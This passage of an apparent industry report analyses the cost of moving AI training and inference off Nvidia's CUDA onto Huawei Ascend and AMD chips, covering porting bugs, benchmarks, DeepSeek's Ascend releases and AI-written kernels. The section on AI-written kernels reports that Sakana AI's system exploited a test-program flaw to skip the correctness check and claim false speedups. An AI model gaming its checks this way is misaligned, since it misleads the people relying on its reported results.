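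Suppose a token has four heads, whose values for one entry are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and merging averages them. The second stage should receive 1, 2, 3 and 6 but gets 3, 3, 3 and 3. The data has the right size and the numbers look plausible, so nothing crashes. The remaining layers then run on states that no longer contain the differences between the heads. Yu fixed this by sending all the heads across the boundary and merging them only in the last stage.

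A team that checked only whether the server started would have missed this bug. Yu advises running a trusted version of the model alongside the port and comparing the two models' intermediate results layer by layer. Huawei's own engineers made similar comparisons when they trained MindVL. Every port needs this work, even if it turns out to have no bugs, because nobody knows in advance which ports are faulty.

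### Why combinations of features cause most of the trouble

Yu traces most of the patches to combining pipeline parallelism, image input and mixture-of-experts models on Ascend chips, though each may work on its own. Huawei's reference deployment of the text model had a single pipeline stage, so nobody following it would have run the code that merged the heads too early.

No company can practically test every combination. If a plugin has ten features that users can turn on or off, ten tests cover each feature alone and 45 cover every pair, but there are 1,024 possible settings. Each new model design or software version makes earlier tests less reliable. Nvidia cannot test everything either, but its many users find more of the bad combinations.

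A vendor's list of supported features can therefore be accurate and still mislead a buyer. A system that starts successfully can mislead them too. Yu found that the plugin's startup checks ran different code than real requests did, and several faults appeared only when requests arrived.

### How much weight the study can bear

Yu's study covers one vendor, one server and one series of plugin versions (0.13). Yu deliberately chose models that exercise the least tested parts of the software, and expects simpler models to cause less trouble and later plugin versions to fix some of the faults. The throughput figures are rough observations from running the service.

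Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia GPUs under controlled conditions, which is the study's biggest gap. The image model seems to be a custom combination rather than a standard release, and some of the twelve patches might have been needed on any chip. For example, a program that sets aside memory only for text-only models would fail on an Nvidia GPU too. The study therefore provides good evidence of the kinds of fault a customer can expect, but little evidence of how many more there are than on Nvidia's chips.

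Yu also concludes that most of the total cost is engineering work rather than hardware. That may well be right, but Yu counted patches, not hours or money, so the study cannot establish it.

Both workloads eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, two sets of difficult questions about images, and matched or beat the same model running in its original software.

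### Training costs more to move than inference

Training is harder to port because it needs kernels that calculate the error signals as well as the answers, and a small fault can build up over weeks. The available figures are industry estimates, not measurements. The best known comes from an August 2026 South China Morning Post article, *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*. VnEconomy's summary of it, in *Vì sao các hệ thống AI hàng đầu Trung Quốc*, reports that James Wang, who develops models at a university research institute in Shanghai, said his team could need at least 50% more time and money if it moved to Ascend. His estimate covers only his own team, whose software depends heavily on CUDA, and is not an average for China.

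An engineer in Beijing who had worked on such moves told the newspaper that the effort depends on the model. Training DeepSeek's open models, or smaller models derived from them, on Ascend might take two or three engineers an extra month. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, might take about ten engineers more than six months. At an illustrative $20,000 per engineer per month, the Kimi K3 port would cost about $1.2 million, which a company training a frontier model can easily afford. The six-month delay is probably worse, because rivals release new models in the meantime.

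*Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, a news report, says an executive at a leading Chinese technology company expected a switch to Huawei to disrupt AI development for about three months. This estimate falls between the two above.

Porting a model to another chip for inference can be very quick if the chipmaker does the work. Huawei's chips and Alibaba's systems both supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Huawei's chips had also supported DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on its release day.

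### Huawei's engineers and the reputation of CANN

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that users of Huawei's Ascend chips, and some of Huawei's own staff, found its CANN software unstable and its errors hard to trace. A year later, Blablová and Rahman described the software for Chinese chips as prone to bugs and poorly documented.

Huawei has tried to make up for this by sending engineers to its customers. It placed a team at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The engineers take on some of the customer's porting work, and Huawei learns which operations its customers lack. But DeepSeek still gave up an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, and Huawei cannot station a team at every university laboratory.

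More recent evidence is better for Huawei. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its software packages, including its attention and matrix multiplication kernels. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". The Freedom Bunker blog post *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips.

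Shan and Patel's verdict seems to conflict with Yu's experience only a few months earlier. Part of the difference is probably the chip, since Yu used the older Ascend 910. It also matters who does the port. DeepSeek designs its own models, writes its own kernels and works closely with Huawei, while Yu mentions no such help. Shan and Patel argue that neither company could have done this alone. DeepSeek's code should make the next port easier for anyone who wants to run a DeepSeek model on an Ascend 950, but it will help less with other kinds of model or older chips.

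### How far AMD has closed the gap

A rival's software can improve quickly when outsiders test it regularly, as AMD's did. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis found so many bugs in the MI300X's software in December 2024 that it gave AMD no chance of catching up. For many months, SemiAnalysis reported more bugs to AMD than anyone else did, and dozens of AMD engineers worked through its reports. By April 2025, AMD was working with much more urgency, according to Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) in *AMD 2.0*.

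SemiAnalysis runs a public inference benchmark, InferenceX. Its *InferenceX Research* lists a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X, the company's main AI chip before the new MI400 series. Peak output rose from 1,300 tokens per second per chip in February 2026 to 6,400 in May. The gain came from three sets of new kernels and from splitting the model over two or four of the same chips instead of eight. A buyer who measured the MI355X in February would have put its useful speed at about a fifth of what it reached three months later, and so would have badly misjudged the economics of switching.

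How another chip compares with Nvidia's depends on how fast each user wants answers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that a server handling fewer requests at once can answer each one faster, but produces fewer tokens per hour for the same hardware cost. The chip that produces the most tokens for the money can therefore change as the required speed rises.

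Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced a harder version of the benchmark in August 2026, based on long sessions in which AI agents write code. They found that Nvidia did very well on many leading models and AMD did well on some, in specific comparisons. The individual results vary widely:

- On GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second for each user, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. Both companies' chips ran SGLang, an open-source program similar to vLLM.
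- On Kimi K3, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, over part of the range of speeds. It did so with ATOM, AMD's own serving program, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports.
- On DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that the MI355X fell behind Nvidia's B200 at high throughput, where AMD's kernels still needed work, although it has 1.5 times as much memory.

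AMD's chip can thus perform very poorly or very well in tests depending on the software used to run it. Customers may also find the good results hard to obtain. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis's earlier 2026 tests, ATOM lacked some critical features, practically nobody used it in production, and AMD was at least six months behind on open-source software for spreading inference over many chips.

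Nvidia's own older chips can have the same problem. The H100 generation ran Kimi K3 poorly because nobody had written tuned kernels for that model. The same chips had run DeepSeek R1 well for years, after sustained work on kernels for it.

SemiAnalysis acknowledges in *AgentX industry impact* that it has worked with AMD on its software development for several years, so it is not a detached observer. The chipmakers also choose benchmark settings that suit them. In March 2026 Nvidia used InferenceX data to advertise its costs, and AMD responded with results from the same benchmark, using a different number format and no speculative decoding. Under those settings, AMD's MI355X was cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 (Hardwareluxx, *GTC 2026*).

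Results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for which companies submit their own scores, are also mixed. HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek R1 in the September 2026 round. However, Nvidia's largest GB200 and GB300 entries had only 288 chips. The GB300 led on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in the 8-chip and 72-chip groups.

Nvidia's software improvements since the previous round also raised its speed by up to 1.6 times, and its new Vera Rubin chips were 95% faster than the GB300. AMD has since claimed that its MI455X is up to 30% faster than Vera Rubin on DeepSeek R1. But PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that AMD compared its own October laboratory measurement with Nvidia's published September result, rather than testing both chips under the same conditions.

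In less than two years, AMD went from having software that SemiAnalysis called broken to winning some comparisons and losing others by a factor of up to five. These 2026 results are all for inference, so they do not show whether AMD has caught up as far in training.

### Costs that return with every version

Some porting work happens only once, when engineers rewrite the kernels that a system needs and check that the port gives correct results. Other work has to be repeated whenever the model, the chip's software or the serving program changes. Yu calls this a recurring "tax" of patching, tuning and checking, because a patch written for one version of the plugin may fail or do harm in the next.

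In VeOmni, a training library from ByteDance, both a new model design and a new software version have created work. *Get Started with Ascend NPU*, a VeOmni guide, says that Qwen3.5 needs special Ascend kernels for a type of layer called Gated DeltaNet, and that general testing on Ascend chips is still to come. It has no such warning for the older Qwen3. New layers need new kernels on Nvidia's chips too, but the layers' inventors have usually written those already.

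VeOmni's *Installation with Ascend NPU (x86)* requires version 2.10.0 of torch_npu and a version of CANN that matches both torch_npu and the chip. Nvidia's users also have to match versions, but on Ascend a customer with private patches must recheck them after each version change.

These small jobs can eventually take as much work as the original port. For example, if a port takes 60 months of one engineer's work and each of four updates a year takes five months, the updates will have taken as much work as the port after three years. The customer has less work to do if the chipmaker adopts its fixes, which is why Yu recommends contributing them to Huawei's plugin. As long as Yu's twelve patches stay private, Yu has to maintain them, and the next team with a similar model may have to write them again.

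## Ways of writing AI software that does not depend on CUDA

Developers have several ways to avoid rewriting every kernel by hand for each make of chip. Each one replaces a different part of the software between PyTorch and the chip.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it usually breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (HIP, ZLUDA) | CUDA source code, or a compiled CUDA program | Code for another maker's GPU | Nvidia-only instructions and libraries |
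| PyTorch backend (torch_npu) | Ordinary PyTorch code | Calls to another chipmaker's library | Missing operations and hand-written CUDA kernels |
| Graph compiler (XLA) | A whole calculation | One program for the chip | Data whose size keeps changing, and new kinds of operation |
| Tile language (Triton, TileLang) | A description of the work on one block of data | A kernel for each supported chip | Speed, until somebody tunes it for the chip |
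| AI-written kernels | An operation and a correct version of it | A kernel in any of these languages | Errors that the tests miss |

### Translating CUDA programs

AMD's HIP translates CUDA source code. A tool renames CUDA's functions, so that `cudaMalloc`, which reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`, and replaces calls to cuBLAS with calls to AMD's equivalent. AMD's compiler then turns the result into instructions for AMD's chips. The tool cannot translate PTX instructions written directly into a kernel, and the fastest matrix multiplication and attention kernels contain many of these.

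Code that translates cleanly can still give wrong answers. A GPU runs threads (parallel copies of a small program called a kernel) in groups of a fixed size. *libtriton_jit*, an open-source package for running kernels on several makes of chip, lists groups of 32 for Nvidia and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, but 64 for Tianshu, which is also Chinese. AMD's data-centre GPUs also use 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 might add up one number from each thread by combining threads 16 places apart, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Those steps cover only 32 threads, so on a chip with groups of 64 the kernel can leave out half of the numbers without any error message.

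ZLUDA works on compiled programs, so the user does not need the source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver, receives the program's PTX and translates it into AMD's instructions as the program runs. It cannot translate programs that contain only finished machine code for particular Nvidia chips. It also needs a substitute for every closed Nvidia library that a program calls. AMD funded the project for a time and then dropped it. The developer published the code in early 2024, withdrew it at AMD's request a few months later, and started again with another backer.

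These tools help little with Huawei's Ascend chips, which differ from Nvidia's GPUs much more than AMD's GPUs do. A CUDA programmer describes what one thread does, and the GPU runs thousands of such threads. Older Ascend chips instead apply each instruction to a long row of numbers. The Ascend 950 generation, which includes the 950PR and 950DT, supports both styles. Programmers can therefore keep more of the logic of a CUDA kernel that sorts or gathers data, but they still have to rewrite the code in Huawei's language.

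Matrix multiplication is harder to port. In Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, the programmer has to state which of the chip's memories holds each matrix, along with its layout and number format, according to the guide *Matmul usage*. The permitted memories depend on the chip model.

### Adding a chip to PyTorch

With Huawei's torch_npu add-on, a PyTorch model that uses only common operations can run unchanged on Ascend chips. In *BitCPM4-CANN-1B*, the developer gcw_yatvyzfH (May 2026) reported running a small model with the standard Llama design on two Ascend 910Bs without changing any code. The evidence is that the model gave sensible answers to prompts, such as one about the capital of China, but such answers would not reveal small numerical errors. Yu's twelve patches, by contrast, were for large models with unusual designs.

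Fixes to a backend may also require new versions of the software beneath it. The *Release Notes* of vLLM's Ascend plugin describe a new way of recording kernels for quick replay, which removes a limit on the number of recordings. The new method requires at least version 25.5.1 of Huawei's driver package and version 8.5.0 of CANN. A company that rents its chips may have to wait for the cloud provider to update the driver.

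### Compiling the whole calculation

PyTorch normally calls one kernel after another, and each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its result back. Multiplying a large matrix by a number, adding another number and replacing negative results with zero takes three kernels, which together make three reads and three writes. A compiler that is given all three operations in advance can merge them into one kernel that reads the matrix once and writes the result once, which reduces memory traffic to a third.

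Google's XLA compiles models for TPUs and can also compile them for GPUs. It takes the calculation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each link is a matrix passed between operations. It merges operations, chooses a memory layout for each matrix, and schedules when data is copied. A researcher who writes a model in JAX never has to deal with the TPU's instructions.

XLA requires the size of every matrix to be fixed at compile time, so prompts of 1,100 and 1,101 tokens would need separate programs. Compiling a large model can take minutes, so engineers pad prompts to a few standard lengths. If the next standard length above 1,100 is 2,048, about 46% of the positions the chip processes for a 1,100-token prompt are padding.

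In CANN's measurements for Huawei's open-source DeepSeek V4 Flash recipe, compilation reduced the time for one small step of the model from 30 microseconds to 7.5 when the sizes were fixed, and to 10 when they could change. The whole model will speed up by much less, because these times cover only that step.

A compiler can also miss improvements that need a new algorithm. FlashAttention avoids storing the table of scores by correcting the softmax as it goes along, a method that merging the original operations would not have produced. Google therefore offers Pallas, a language for writing TPU kernels by hand, but its users must again know how the chip works.

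### Describing the work in tiles

A tile language is a compromise between CUDA, where the programmer controls each thread, and XLA, where the compiler controls almost everything. The best known is Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021. The programmer writes Python-like code for one block of the result, and the compiler works out what each thread must do. This is roughly how a matrix multiplication C = A × B looks:

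```
for each block of C, 128 rows by 256 columns:
    total = a 128 × 256 block of zeros, in 32-bit numbers
    for each step of 64 along the shared dimension:
        a = load a 128 × 64 tile of A
        b = load a 64 × 256 tile of B
        total = total + a × b
    store total in C as 16-bit numbers
```

The compiler assigns work to threads, arranges each tile in fast memory, selects the chip's matrix instructions, and inserts the copies and waits between them. In CUDA, these details can take hundreds of lines and are the least portable part of the kernel.

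The programmer still chooses the numbers 128, 256 and 64, and how many pairs of tiles to keep in fast memory. At these sizes a pair takes 48 KB, as in the earlier H100 example, and an MI300X core has room for only one, so it cannot load the next pair while working on the current one. Reducing the block to 128 × 128 and the step to 32 shrinks a pair to 16 KB, so three fit in the core. But each number loaded is then used in 64 multiplications on average instead of 85, so the kernel has to load a third more data.

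The best compromise depends on the chip and the matrix sizes, so programmers usually list a few dozen combinations of settings and have the software time them all. This works for a new chip as long as the list contains a good combination for it and the chip does not need a differently organised kernel.

Triton has helped Nvidia's rivals because PyTorch's compiler produces Triton code for GPUs. A chipmaker that supports Triton can run much of what PyTorch compiles, including operations it has not written kernels for. *libtriton_jit* can run Triton functions on Nvidia, Moore Threads, Ascend and Tianshu chips, with separate supporting code for each.

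TileLang, which researchers at Peking University started, gives programmers more control than Triton, such as letting them choose which memory holds a tile. Its developers released it as open source in January 2025, and a version for Ascend followed that September. According to SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend*, the Ascend version uses TVM, an older open-source compiler, to turn the Python-like code into code for Huawei's tools. Those tools produce the machine instructions, so the user still depends on CANN.

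A kernel written in a portable language may still run only on certain chips. DeepSeek's TileLang kernel collection, TileKernels, at first required an Nvidia GPU of the H100 generation or newer, which excluded Nvidia's older A100, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek Quietly Open‑Sources TileKernels to Push GPU Performance to Its Limits*. DeepSeek had to add Ascend support later.

### DeepSeek's release of 30 September 2026

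DeepSeek announced Ascend support for a set of tools it had previously published for Nvidia's chips. Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that one of them, TileLang, has "a simpler programming model" than CUDA. DeepSeek did not invent TileLang, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应* lists under a separate group called tile-ai. The article lists the other five packages under DeepSeek.

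Only two of the packages were new, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices. DeepEP-Ascend is for mixture-of-experts models, where it sends tokens to experts on other chips and brings back the results. The rest were updates to existing projects: TileKernels, FlashMLA for attention, and DeepSelect for picking the largest values from a list.

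DeepGEMM-Ascend's most useful feature for other developers is its matching interface, with the same Python package name and the same form of functions as the Nvidia version. Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) explains that the package handles Ascend's special instructions and memory layouts internally. A model that already calls DeepGEMM should therefore need few changes at that point in its code, but the matching interface does not help a model that calls some other CUDA kernel.

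According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, DeepSeek also said that most of the kernels it used to train its V4 models are written in TileLang, and that every TileLang kernel in its training now has a fast Ascend version. If so, DeepSeek has done much of the kernel work for training on Ascend. This does not show that it has trained a large model there, which would also test the network, numerical accuracy over weeks and the handling of failures.

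DeepSeek reported reaching 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication under some conditions. This is good evidence about the software, but it does not show that the chip is fast, because the peak is low. The result is also hard to compare with the 70 to 75% that SemiAnalysis measured on the H100. DeepSeek's figure is a best case, and outsiders cannot yet repeat its tests because it ran them on a proof-of-concept kit that it does not distribute publicly. The 950DT's peak is also easier to reach, because the chip has less than a quarter of the B200's arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers but half of its memory bandwidth, so its arithmetic units need less data to stay busy.

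The new packages run only on Ascend 950 chips, and DeepEP-Ascend also requires a particular kind of memory link between the chips. One option for owners of older chips is an earlier, separate package, also called *DeepEP-Ascend*, which supports the two previous generations of Huawei's systems. DeepSeek's packages for Nvidia chips have similar limits. *DeepGEMM*, for example, requires a GPU of the H100 or B200 generation, though far more people can get an H100 than an Ascend 950.

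Early interest in the Ascend versions was small. TechRadar counted 515 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) for DeepGEMM-Ascend against 8,522 for the Nvidia version, and 224 for DeepEP-Ascend against more than 10,200. But the Nvidia versions had been public for over a year and a half, and stars measure attention rather than use. A few large Chinese companies could run most of the country's Ascend 950s without adding many stars.

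TileLang could matter more outside Huawei. TechRadar suggests that about half a dozen Chinese chipmakers are settling on it as a common layer. There was some sign of this in September 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with TileLang versions of its new kernels. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon and Hygon, two of Huawei's domestic rivals, also quickly announced support for the model. A shared language would let these companies use the same kernels, though each would still have to build a good compiler for its own chip.

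### The same software in a live service

DeepSeek followed the September tools with DeepInfer, the program with which it serves its models to users. Its Ascend version appeared on 1 December 2026, together with data from about two hours of real traffic on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives the figures for the Ascend 950DT and for an unnamed rival, which the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200:

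| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 |
| Speed of each answer (tokens per second) | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices (yuan) | 118 | 318.1 |

The last row gives a rough value for r, the useful work a rival's chip does in an hour relative to Nvidia's. Here r is about 0.37, so an hour on a 950DT would have to cost less than 37% of an hour on the Nvidia chip for switching to save money. Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, electricity or maintenance, so the data cannot show which chip is cheaper.

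Deutsche Bank estimated that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80% when it serves the model on the 950DT, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank treats this as an upper estimate because DeepSeek may pay Huawei less than other customers do. Even at that margin, the service could be less profitable than it would be on Nvidia's chips.

The 277-millisecond wait is less remarkable than the average request's length of about 98,000 input tokens suggests, because 97.2% of the input came from a cache of earlier calculations. The chip had to process only about 2,700 new tokens per request. Processing new input is one of the 950DT's weaknesses. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports 26,030 tokens per second for this stage, compared with 77,740 on Blackwell. A service whose users rarely repeat the same text would probably find the Huawei chip less attractive.

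Better software and a larger group of chips had already raised the output of each 950DT to about 2.75 times its earlier level. TecnoAndroid reports that each chip went from generating 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800 after DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32 and improved the kernels and communication. AMD's rapid gains on the MI355X were of a similar kind.

DeepSeek's open-source inference code supports only one model and requires version 9.3 of CANN. It also leaves out the cache system, the load balancing and other parts of a live service, as 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes. In DeepSeek's own figures, the cache system supplied 97.2% of the input. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects small and medium-sized teams to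 use the code directly instead of starting from scratch, which seems too optimistic given these limits.

DeepSeek says the smallest efficient setup is 128 chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. ServerNews also reports that two functions that guarantee identical results on repeated runs work only on Nvidia's chips. Without them, an engineer who gets a different result on a second run on Ascend has to determine whether harmless rounding or a fault caused it.

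Even so, engineers can now read code that has handled heavy traffic on Huawei's chips, which usually helps more than reading a manual. The code's open-source licence lets anyone copy and change it.

### The opening of CANN

DeepSeek's tools build on Huawei's CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*), so their users are still tied to a chipmaker's platform. But Huawei has been opening this platform since August 2025, whereas Nvidia keeps much of CUDA closed. Huawei promised to publish the source code of most of CANN and the interfaces that let third-party tools use its compiler.

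Outsiders can now read and change many of the pieces. *CATLASS*, a set of templates for fast matrix multiplication similar to Nvidia's CUTLASS, added examples for the Ascend 950 in its April 2026 version. *SHMEM*, a library that lets chips read and write each other's memory, extended its support for the 950 in July. Its developers warned users to check the release notes before upgrading, because the new version changed how some operations signal that they have finished. A program that relied on the old behaviour might read data too early.

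Installation has also become simpler. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* describe support for pip, the standard installer for Python software, and a package that installs the driver and programming tools together. These features are ordinary, but they matter because students and hobbyists, who were many of CUDA's early users, often give up during installation.

Huawei says CANN's community has 5,200 active developers a month and that 61% of its developers come from outside the company, which would be about 3,200 people if the percentage applies to the monthly figure. Nvidia claims millions of CUDA developers. Huawei's community is clearly much smaller, but the exact ratio is unknown because Nvidia does not count only developers active in a given month. Whether Huawei's community is large enough depends on what the outside developers do, since a hundred engineers who write kernels for popular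 models could help other users more than thousands who only report faults.

### Kernels written by AI models

Writing kernels is unusually well suited to AI models because a program can check much of the work. The model receives an operation in PyTorch and writes a kernel for it. A test program compiles the kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's on random inputs, and measures its speed. It returns any errors to the model, which tries again, often dozens of times.

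KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025, has 250 such tasks for Nvidia GPUs. The best models at that time produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's in fewer than 20% of cases. Within a year, Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system had produced correct kernels for all 250. It also reported correct kernels for all 160 PyTorch operations it tested on each of three makes of chip, Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's own. Meta ran these tests itself, and the correctness results don't show how fast the kernels are.

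Ascend kernels are harder for AI models to write because the models have been trained on much less Ascend code. In AscendKernelGen, a study from January 2026, a general model produced no complex Ascend kernels that compiled. After training on Ascend examples, and with ten attempts at each task, it produced kernels that compiled for about 95% of the tasks and correct ones for about 64%.

AscendCraft, from the same month, had a model first write the kernel in a simple language similar to a tile language, then translate it in stages into Ascend C. About 90% of its kernels were correct, and about 46% ran at least as fast as Huawei's own operations as PyTorch normally calls them. The contrast with AscendKernelGen suggests that a simpler intermediate language helps AI models as well as people, though the two studies used different tasks.

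AccelOpt, a system from late 2025 that repeatedly rewrites kernels and records which changes helped, has also sped up code for Amazon's Trainium chips. Starting with kernels that already worked, it raised their average speed on Trainium2 from 45% to 59% of the achievable peak. Coding models have improved considerably since these studies, so newer ones would probably do better.

A flawed test program can pass an incorrect kernel. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside engineers soon found that some of the results were false, and Sakana admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test program to avoid the correctness check. Even without such an exploit, tests can miss errors if they cover too few matrix sizes. If every test matrix has 4,096 rows and each tile has 128, the rows divide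 evenly, and the tests never run the code for a partly filled tile.

### Will coding models end the dependence on CUDA?

If AI models can write kernels for any chip, a large library of existing CUDA kernels should be worth much less, because replacing it would cost less. But writing kernels is only part of the cost of leaving Nvidia.

Validation is the first difficulty. Random tests on one kernel take seconds, but a subtle fault may appear only after weeks of training. An AI model can compare intermediate results layer by layer and suggest where a fault lies, but it cannot shorten a long test run. The comparison also requires a trusted version, which for a new model usually runs on Nvidia's chips.

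Most of Yu's bugs came from combinations of features rather than from a badly written kernel, so a system that produced perfect kernels would not have fixed them. Coding agents could write and run many more tests of such combinations than people can. But each test of a large model occupies a server full of scarce chips, so the agents could not cover every combination either.

Undocumented hardware is even harder to program. When a chip fails inside a compiled operation, as Yu's did, neither a person nor an AI model has much information for finding the cause. Huawei's decision to open CANN's source code should help, because coding models can read it as well as people can, though they cannot read the chip's design.

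AI models may be most useful for the small repairs that each new software version requires. The developers of vLLM's Ascend plugin use AI agents to keep it compatible with changes to vLLM. The agent works through the changes in small steps, adapting the plugin and moving on only when the automatic tests pass, apart from failures caused by the test environment. If it cannot fix a failure within a set number of attempts, it stops and saves its work for a person. This is a sensible design, but it catches only the faults that the tests cover.

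The effect on a buyer depends on how much of the porting cost F goes to writing code. If half of it does, and AI cuts that half to a tenth while validation costs the same as before, F falls by 45%. In the earlier example, where the rival's chip cost 60% as much as Nvidia's and was 70% as fast, switching broke even when a job cost seven times as much as porting the software. Now it would break even at about four times the original porting cost. AI can also speed up the rival's kernels, but Nvidia's engineers can use the same models to speed up their own.

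A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips benefits from the lower porting cost, F, whether or not Nvidia's kernels improve. The Chinese company with a $10 million job and an original porting cost of $5 million would have gone ahead only if the job was worth more than about $13.6 million to it. The lower porting cost reduces that threshold to about $11.3 million.

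## Why large training runs depend on the network between chips

Chips wait for results from one another at every step of a large training run, and even the best kernels can't speed up a chip while it waits. How long they wait depends on how engineers split the model, how fast the links between chips are, and whether the chips have other work to do in the meantime.

### Four ways to split a model

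Each training step has two passes through the model. In the forward pass, each layer turns the numbers that represent each token, called activations, into new activations for the next layer. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and calculate an error signal, called a gradient, for each parameter. Engineers can divide this work among chips in four ways and usually combine several.

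| Kind of parallelism | What a chip holds | What it sends | How often | Can it calculate meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model, with its own share of the text | Gradients for every parameter | Once per training step | Mostly, because the last layers' gradients are ready early |
| Pipeline | A few of the layers | Activations to the next stage, and their gradients back | Once each way for every piece of the batch | Yes, on another piece |
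| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Activations, which the group must add up | About four times per layer | Hardly, because the next operation needs the sum |
| Expert | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's activations, to its experts and back | Four times per expert layer | Only if it has a second batch to work on |

The amount of data GPUs exchange depends heavily on how training is divided among them. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a model with 128 million parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, on eight GPUs. Its figures imply that, in a training step of 524,288 tokens, data parallelism sums 0.26 GB of gradients across the GPUs once, pipeline parallelism sends 1.6 GB across each boundary between stages in 32 transfers, and tensor parallelism sums a total of 38.7 GB of activations in 768 separate operations. The gap is narrower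 for bigger models because, for the same amount of text, gradients grow faster than activations.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data between chips, but it can leave them idle. In the simplest version that Avesani and colleagues describe, the forward pass through eight stages takes 240 milliseconds, and each GPU works for only 20 or 40 milliseconds of that time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into pieces so that stages can work on different pieces at once. Some stages still sit idle at the start and end of each step, and engineers call these gaps bubbles.

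Expert parallelism has the least regular traffic. In data and tensor parallelism, the chips perform an all-reduce, which adds up their numbers and gives every chip the same total. Expert parallelism needs an all-to-all exchange, in which each chip sends different data to each of the others. The model assigns each token to experts as it runs, so the traffic changes from batch to batch, and an expert that receives too many tokens can overload the chip that holds it.

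*NIXT* (2026), a paper on monitoring Nvidia's communication software, describes a training job that combined these methods. The job ran Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model on 2,048 H100 GPUs, with eight in each server. It split each layer across the eight GPUs of one server and divided the stack of layers among eight servers. Each copy of the model took up 64 GPUs, so the cluster could run 32 copies in data parallel.

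### How long an all-reduce takes

The usual method for large amounts of data arranges the chips in a ring. Suppose four chips each have a full set of gradients, cut into four blocks. In each of the first three steps, every chip sends one block to its neighbour on the right and adds the block it receives from the left to its own copy. Each chip then has the complete total for one block. In three more steps, the chips pass these totals around the ring until every chip has all four.

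With n chips, this takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each one a chip sends 1/n of the data. If the gradients take up S bytes and each chip can send B bytes per second in one direction, the time is

$$t = \frac{2(n-1)}{n} \times \frac{S}{B}$$

The fraction is 1.75 for eight chips and almost exactly 2 for a thousand, so adding chips hardly lengthens the transfer.

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so in a large ring every chip sends about 280 GB. Sending that much takes 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of the network card usually paired with an H100, and 0.62 seconds at 450 GB/s, the one-way speed of the H100's NVLink.

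How much a 5.6-second exchange slows training depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each H100 handles 4,096 tokens per step at an MFU of 40%, the calculation takes about 4.3 seconds. If calculation and communication did not overlap, the chips would spend more than half of each step waiting for the slow network, compared with about an eighth for the fast one. Giving each chip more tokens per step would reduce the share of time spent waiting, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more from each step.

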